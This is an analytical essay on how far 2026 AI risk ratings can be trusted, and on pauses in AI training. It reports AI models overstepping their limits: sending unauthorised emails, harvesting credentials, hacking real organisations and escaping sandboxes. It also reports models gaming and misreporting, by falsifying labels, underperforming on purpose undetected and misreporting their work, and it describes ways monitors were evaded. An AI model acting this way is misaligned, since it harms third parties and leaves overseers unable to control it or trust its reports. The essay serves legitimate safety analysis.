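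Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes three main claims. The first is about what to expect of the model before anyone tests it, and is based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models even for research. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment with Kimi K2.6 weakens this claim somewhat, though nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 has the traits they first gave Kimi.

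The second claim is that Anthropic looked for dangerous aims and found none, though it did find limited misalignment that depended on the situation. Anthropic adds that there was little risk that training had spoiled the tests. Training can do this if it includes the test material, or if developers keep adjusting a model to improve its score until a good score no longer indicates good behaviour.

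The third claim is that the model could not have undermined the assessment. This claim rests partly on Opus 4.6 being unreliable on complex tasks, which would have made a deception hard to keep up. So the argument about what the model would do depends partly on what it can't do, and that support weakens as models improve. If two models do equally well in the tests, the safety case for the more capable one is weaker, because it is more likely to have fooled the testers.

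Anthropic seems to have anticipated this. Two months later, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included a long part on monitoring the training process, including attempts to defeat the monitors. It also had separate sections on whether the model can reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively, the skills that would let a misaligned model pass an assessment.

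According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission to finish a task. In internal trials, the model also aggressively collected authentication tokens, which give a program access to other systems. Anthropic still rated the overall risk very low. It said the model was trying to complete its task by any means, and that better instructions could correct this.

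Much of the disagreement depends on this explanation. If overeagerness is different from having hostile aims, then a hundred unauthorised emails are little evidence about the chance of sabotage. Mowshowitz rejects the distinction in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, which discusses an OpenAI model that had also gone beyond its limits. He argues that a model that gets round its instructions to finish a job shows the most classic failure of alignment, and that patching each instance leaves the cause in place. Both views may be partly right. An overeager model does not plan against its makers, which matters a good deal for whether anyone can catch it, but it can still do great damage if the job is large and its permissions are wide.

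### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low in July 2026 and that of Opus 5.5 as low in September. Neither rating has a number attached, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold. A regulator who adopted Clymer and colleagues' sample limit of 0.1 per cent could not tell from the ratings whether either model met it.

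The August risk report came between the two ratings and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) gives a machine-written summary, so its details need some caution. It describes an internal model, more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic decided not to release because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. If that is right, Anthropic considered the model suitable for its own staff to use but not for public release.

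The change of rating counts a little in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted only to reassure its customers would have kept the old rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The 186-page August report improved his opinion moderately, on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. He also notes that the trust that helps govern the company did not ask for an outside review of the report. METR did review the section on automated research, but the misalignment rating remained Anthropic's own judgement.

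### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The first three rows below come from runs in which the models reasoned for as long as their settings allowed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
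|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy system during nearly impossible hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, under the rules users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

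These are large improvements, and OpenAI took some care in measuring them. It wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have learned the answers. It designed the decoy test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and did not train Astra on imitations of that incident. It did penalise cheating in other tasks, and the test shows that this training carried over to a new situation.

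On its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model and cites the zero result from the decoy test. The system card, unlike the launch claim, includes the caveat that the test used two planted services and one kind of task, so a zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI expanded its caveats on 9 September, six days after the release.

The test in the last row of the table comes closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, replayed each up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending, with a simulator replacing the tools. A monitor graded each ending from 0 to 4, where 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at that level and Sol received 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications,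 and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, but it engaged in most other kinds of misconduct less often.

Neither model received a 4, the grade for an action that belongs to a wider misaligned plan. By the rule of three, no such flags in 54,218 tasks means a rate below about one in 18,000 tasks, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds only if the tasks are independent, the replay resembles real work, and the monitor detects such plans.

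OpenAI checked the second condition by asking another model to pick the real record out of each pair. The model mistook the replay for the real record 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the replays were perfect imitations. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of replays, against 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either Astra or Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

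The monitor is harder to check because Astra has become harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought are often shorter and leave out evidence that a monitor needs. Astra can also shape its chains of thought when told to, for example by avoiding particular words. It managed this in 60.9 per cent of medium-length chains, against 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. By a rough calculation, if the monitor catches Astra's serious misconduct less than 47 per cent as often as it catches Sol's, then Astra's true rate of such misconduct is higher than Sol's. A gap that wide seems unlikely for destructive acts, which OpenAI expects a monitor to notice from the actions alone. It seems more plausible for subtle misconduct, which looks like an honest mistake.

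When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests without getting caught, Astra succeeded even against monitors built to detect this. This also weakens inability arguments, which depend on the model trying its best in tests. Results were better in a harder exercise, where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's own systems. Monitors with access only to Astra's reasoning often missed the sabotage, but a sensitive monitor with access to its actions as well missed almost nothing. Astra had some success in keeping OpenAI's production monitor from raising the top-priority alarm, which pages the security team. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text.

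OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new settings. The system card does not define the limit.

### What the outside testers wrote

The claim that Astra recognises tests about half the time, and that the testers could draw no conclusion, comes from a paragraph in the system card where OpenAI summarises work by Apollo Research. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version of the model and could read its reasoning on two of them. It tried six scenarios designed to bring out deception and sabotage. At Astra's second-highest reasoning setting, 41.1 per cent of samples contained a remark showing awareness of a test, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, 50.6 per cent did.

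"Half the time" means that Astra wrote that it suspected a test in half of the runs in these six settings. It may have noticed more often without saying so, as the open models that Heidari and colleagues studied did. Apollo concluded, in OpenAI's words, that with so much awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

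Apollo reported that, in a simulated study of the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how false labels would harm the models under study, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, though, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

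AISI tested whether Astra would attack systems it was not authorized to attack. It gave the model hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities and making honest contributions until the developers trusted it enough to accept malicious code. Forbidding internet access more explicitly in the rules reduced this to 2 of 500 runs, which is still a significant rate for a crime. In most runs Astra asked for permission, and in some it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

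Astra often considered that the whole scenario might be simulated, and sometimes it spotted real errors in the simulation. AISI doesn't know how much this affected Astra's behavior. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside tests. Evaluation awareness can therefore weaken the evidence from bad results as well as good ones. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing something they should not have done. AISI also looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none.

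AISI's later work complicates OpenAI's comparison with Sol. At the end of September, The Next Web reported that Astra, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, had completed a simulated attack of this kind in somewhat under a third of AISI's runs, more than four times Sol's rate. In OpenAI's decoy test, by contrast, Astra had stayed within its task far better than Sol. One possible reason for the difference is that AISI counted completed attacks and Astra may simply be better at completing them, though that would not much reassure a public exposed to such attacks.

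### A safety case for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

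*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes three kinds of protection that the documentation would cover. In training, a developer should clean its data, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and track how often they recognise tests, with thresholds that stop the run. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to disguise it. For containment, a developer should have its own models attack the sandboxes, the closed environments where models train, and keep records that no one can alter. For monitoring, it should watch the run as it happens and be able to pause it automatically.

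According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers review the documents, and that each be able to veto the training run. The safety records of those in charge of training would count in their performance reviews. If nobody answered a high-priority alarm in time, the run would pause automatically.

OpenAI says it is already putting these rules into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it reported that it trains frontier models without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. It monitors all internal use of models with tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also reported introducing safety cases, but the September proposal distinguished basic documentation from full safety cases, and the name alone does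 not show which OpenAI now has.

Sandboxes don't provide confidence in the models themselves. OpenAI says it relies on them because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". This may not be a decisive problem at the training stage. A developer can make what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, that safeguards around the model would prevent it from causing harm, and a regulator can inspect sandboxes and alarms much as it inspects other machinery. But these barriers can fail too, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed, and OpenAI has since rebuilt them.

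Once a model works for millions of customers on their own files and accounts, its developer cannot keep it in a sandbox. OpenAI writes in the Astra system card that alignment is then the main protection and has no substitute, but Apollo found that Astra's good alignment results proved little. The September proposal covers only reinforcement learning, the stage where developers have the most evidence of safety. A cap that adopted it as written would not cover deployment inside or outside the company, where they have the least.

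### METR's reviews and the first embedded evaluators

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot in 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, which had an unredacted copy of the report, agreed with Anthropic's judgement about sabotage. This is the clearest case of an outsider with access to the full evidence endorsing a developer's claim that its released models were safe enough. Those models, Opus 4 and 4.1, were much weaker than today's.

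The reviews of Opus 4.6 were more mixed. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, and asked for more analysis in places. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's general *Risk Report* (2026) does not adequately support its claim that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

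A weak argument for low risk is not evidence that the risk is high. But under a cap the developer has to show that the risk is low, so a regulator who agreed with METR would have had to refuse Opus 4.6. Customers had been using the model for about three months by then. In both cases METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text after the review. Review improved the documents but could not affect the decision to release the model, because Anthropic had already made it.

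METR has also tested the protections directly. For its trial assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start running outside company control. In its progress report for June, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not read the researcher's notes, as they could a model's working notes. If they had, they would have caught the plot almost at once. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

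This is good evidence about the models of early 2026, but it depends on models having to write down their plans, and OpenAI's Astra needs to do that less than its predecessors did. Anthropic's models may not be changing in the same way, but a regulator would still want the exercise repeated for each new generation.

In September, Altman promised, as Amodei had, to let independent evaluators work inside his company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise, because each evaluator gets only the access OpenAI thinks its task needs.

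Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims are more useful to a regulator than a rating because each could turn out false. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The reports can include what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

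In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries. Total scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. On setting a risk tolerance, one developer scored 4 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent in total. A low score does not prove that a company's models are dangerous, since the company may do more than it writes down, and several frameworks have changed since the study. But a regulator could not have adopted any of the twelve as a standard.

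### How far the ratings can be trusted

People who think today's models are mostly well behaved can point to the rate of serious misconduct in replays of ordinary work, which is well below one in a thousand tasks and halved in one generation. The usual fault is overeagerness, which clear instructions reduce. Reviewers with inside access have found faults in the safety arguments but no model that plots against its makers. Risk ratings can also go up, as Anthropic's did in September, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not like the results.

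Much of this evidence compares one model with another, but a cap would require evidence that a model is safe in absolute terms. Astra may well be better aligned than Sol, but that doesn't establish that it is safe, because Sol went round barriers in 64 per cent of runs in one test. Astra is also much better at cyberattacks than Sol, so a fall in the rate of misconduct doesn't by itself make it the safer model to release. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm goes up by half.

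Not all the failures look like overeagerness. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers while working as autonomous agents. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic and one at AISI. These case studies show that such conduct is possible, but not how common it is.

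Sceptics add that the company that wrote the assessment also sells the model. This affects the many judgements where the evidence allows more than one reading, such as what counts as contamination or whether an unauthorised email is a sign of a wider problem. It does not make the assessment false, and the companies have published a good deal that embarrasses them.

OpenAI's general claims go no further than its critics would accept. The company said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This concerns the next models more than the present ones. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of OpenAI's training proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He isn't sure it would be enough,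 but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

Whether any current model is assured well enough depends heavily on its use. The published evidence is probably sufficient for a model that drafts letters under a clerk's supervision, since a lapse does little harm and the clerk can catch it. Astra's 3 per cent rate of unintended outcomes in deliberately difficult office tasks is high enough to worry about for an agent with broad permissions inside a bank or an AI company. For the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, the developers offer words such as "low", which a regulator can compare with a numerical limit only by guessing what number the company had in mind.

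## Incidents, pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

By the end of 2026, the forecasts in AI risk assessments could be compared with what had happened. AI models under test had broken into real organisations, while far more people had used chatbots every week without a catastrophe. Developers had also stopped training or held models back for safety reasons several times, and how those stops began and ended gives some idea of how a cap might work.

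### Tests that reached real targets

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They did it to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR, which investigated the attack, counted about 700 attacking agents. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI research model, which carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, and its training may have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

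KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents that other companies then reported. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. A week later Meta said that its Muse model had hacked a company during a test by an outside firm. In September Google reported that Gemini had got into three companies the previous May.

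AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). AISI's rate is about one action per six runs, whereas Anthropic's count of three organisations in 141,000 runs is one per 47,000. The rates are so far apart partly because AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted organisations that Claude got into. Many of Anthropic's runs may also have given the model no way to reach an outside system. Neither rate measures how often a model would take such actions when customers use it.

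The number of published incidents is a minimum. Google disclosed the May break-ins about four months late, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still reviewing its records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some incidents may never be attributed. The research group Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in a manner typical of OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

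### What a billion users can show

By OpenAI's count, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and no catastrophe has resulted. This is good evidence about common harms. A fault that hurt one user in a million each week would hurt 1,200 people, and if they noticed, some would complain. The developer could then correct the model before most users encountered the fault. For harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, this may be better evidence than any laboratory test, because it comes from actual use.

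The evidence is weaker for harms that people don't notice or don't trace to the chatbot. Someone who loses a folder of files knows that something went wrong, but a company whose software has contained a hidden security flaw for a year may not know about it, and may not suspect the model that wrote the code.

For rare disasters, the number of users makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Almost all of those 1.2 billion people are asking for help with letters, homework or code, and their conversations don't show how much the model would help a skilled person who wanted to make a weapon. That depends on evidence from people who have seriously tried, and some may have. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a statement by Amodei that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the absence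 of an attack without knowing how many such attempts there were and how capable the people behind them were.

Developers also cannot learn from an irreversible harm as they do from ordinary faults, because the first case is already a disaster. Most of the record comes from models that developers have since replaced. By early December, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for three months and Anthropic's newest models for less than one. Neither period is much evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet.

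The incidents show how a disaster might begin. Suppose that each of the 100 organisations OpenAI notified represents one independent incident. None turned into a disaster, so by the rule of three, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 100 such incidents would. The true rate could be close to that limit, in which case another 100 incidents would have about a 95 per cent chance of including a disaster. It could also be 1 in 10,000, which would make the chance about 1 per cent. Better containment should make further incidents less frequent, but a more capable model could do more damage in each.

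Nearly all the known break-ins happened in tests or training, where the safeguards differ from those around a product. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its commercial models at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the cleaner record of commercial use shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on, and would not carry over to a stolen copy or to the next research model before its safeguards were built.

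People who accept all these facts can still disagree about what a developer may risk. The security researcher Sean Heelan argued in September that a company should train models in this way only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. The known incidents of 2026 seem to fall within his limit, since nobody has reported damage that a large company could not pay for. But those incidents involved past models, and a developer would have to show that the same holds for a stronger one.

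### The main stops of 2026

Developers and one government held back models or training for reasons of safety or security several times during the year.

| What stopped | When | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models | February to June | About four months | Use by a small group of partners in cyber defence |
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US government order | From 12 June | Several weeks | Anthropic's other models |
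| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks | Models already in service |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Longer than two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic's training of some unreleased models | After its July disclosures | Several weeks | Models already in service |
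| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Models already in service |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled on 28 September | Permanent | Development from the same base model |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January 2027 | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, and every model on sale |

### How OpenAI stopped and restarted

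After the July attack, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored these abilities fairly quickly with tighter restrictions, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered all training with tools. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it also moved resources towards safety.

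OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later a significant number of jobs were still waiting. The new controls include monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

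This was the first real test of the halt that OpenAI's framework requires at the Critical level. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and in the same post judged its safeguards good enough for release. A partial halt had in effect already happened while the rating was still uncertain. The decision to release came 25 days after the first warning.

OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI judged the model's refusals and the filters sufficient together, and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A regulator with a lower risk tolerance could have refused approval based on the same figures.

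The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors detecting it.

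The exercise was useful because it found weaknesses before an agent under test used them. But its conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the agents in the exercise did not find. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported on a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

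OpenAI ended both of its pauses when it decided that its new protections were good enough. It had set that condition and done the work to meet it. A regulator enforcing a cap would have to state the condition in advance and have someone other than the developer judge whether it was met. METR and Redwood were still reporting weaknesses in late October, so an outside judge might well have kept training paused for longer than 11 days.

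### The model OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety test stopping a model's release. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests. In a Wall Street Journal interview reproduced by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two ways. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

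OpenAI had just reported reducing those faults in GPT-6 Astra, but the next model in the same line behaved worse. So a developer can't assume that better alignment in one model will carry over to the next, even when they are closely related, and an assurance for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to GPT-6.1.

OpenAI released no stronger model in its place that month, so GPT-6 Astra, then less than a month old, remained the company's flagship. OpenAI withheld one finished version, but it hopes to put the base model of GPT-6.1 through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

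That remark affects how far the case generalises. A model that misreports its own work and ignores its limits is a bad product as well as a risk, so OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety judgement favoured the same decision. It also had a good model already on sale. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but that failed a safety test, just after a rival had overtaken the company. The standard was also easier to apply than a cap would be, because OpenAI only had to show that GPT-6.1 was worse than the previous model, not how dangerous it was in absolute terms.

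Even so, the cancelled release makes Westover seem a little too pessimistic in expecting developers to go on much as before under a rule based on safety cases. Nobody outside OpenAI made it cancel the release, and its own researchers raised the concerns. Westover could answer that it is easy to withhold a model that visibly misbehaves in tests, and that he was worried about models that pass.

### Anthropic's delays

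Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for longer. Amodei says the company first had them in February and made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, a small group of partners used them to find and fix weaknesses in their defences. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. He gave this account while defending the company against a critic, and it does not show how much of the delay came from safety work alone. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic judged GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, to be nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. How much time one company's delay gives defenders depends on how quickly others catch up.

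In August Anthropic seemed to be taking the opposite approach to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on the 14th it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its July incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that it had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. The two statements may be compatible, because pausing some training is not the same as pausing the strongest models. But outsiders learned of the pause only afterwards, so they could not have known at the time which company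 was being more cautious.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November differs in that no incident prompted it. Amodei writes that Anthropic decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had, so it put off pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. This comes close to a company capping its own training at the level that can be assured. The important difference is that Anthropic has not published the standard, so nobody outside can tell whether the company will have met it in January.

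Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that improve model capabilities to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei expects continuing smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, though far from all. The company kept all its models on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released on 9 November.

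Amodei also mentions a hold on releases, which some reports confused with the delay in training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing the latest model, but in the passage it quotes, Amodei gives no fixed length for the release hold. He writes that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and that this pushed back some launches. In a separate case, the company limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it tested the model further. He doesn't name the models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The hold must therefore have begun after those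 updates, ended before them or not applied to them.

Some readers doubt that the training delay is much of a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic may have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Others reply that moving researchers to safety work is a real sacrifice, and that employees would probably speak out if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's training schedule, which the evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to see. Investors did not treat the news as a disaster. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, although it may have risen for other reasons.

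### The pledge Anthropic dropped, and the rivals that carried on

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, would have required such a delay because it committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained that the company had made its promises alone, hoping they would lead to a treaty or legislation, and that neither had followed.

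Holden Karnofsky, who helped to originate such policies, thought the old commitments pressured Anthropic's staff to understate what a model could do in their risk assessments, while adding little to safety. A rule that stops a model at a threshold gives its developer a motive to find that the model is just below it. When an estimate lands there, as Anthropic's figure for the effect of AI on its research pace did in August, outsiders will wonder whether it is honest, even if it is. Much of the motive would disappear if someone other than the developer did the measuring, but Karnofsky's point counts heavily against caps that companies administer for themselves.

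Critics can fairly say that Anthropic abandoned its promise in the year the promise became most relevant. The company then held back training in November, though it was not obliged to. Both facts are consistent with a company that wants to be careful and to decide for itself when to be. A regulator cannot infer from either what the company would do if a rival were about to pass it.

Google provided that kind of pressure in the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, a Google manager had said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, which Amodei wants a law to slow. The four releases show that other companies' caution did not hold the industry back, though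 Google was not necessarily careless, since it may have judged each model safe.

Researchers at the leading companies had anticipated this difficulty. In a July letter reported by Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to support an international effort, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

### Who can stop a model, and for how long

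On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). To comply, Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks. The order amounted to a temporary rollback, because it took released models out of service. OpenAI also had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

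A government can get a frontier model withdrawn quickly when it wants to, but export controls were a poor fit for safety. They restrict who may use a model and do not specify what evidence would show that it is safe. A critic in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also objected that the controls kept the models from allied governments just when those governments needed them to defend their own systems. Courts could become another route. In September Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until outside parties had approved its safeguards, but Mowshowitz was unsure whether the case had merit.

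None of these stops halted frontier AI development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest reinforcement learning run, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run to date. Within three months of Astra's release, Anthropic and Google both released new flagship models. Even when a company paused training, it could still run smaller experiments or sell its existing products, and the pause did not restrict its rivals.

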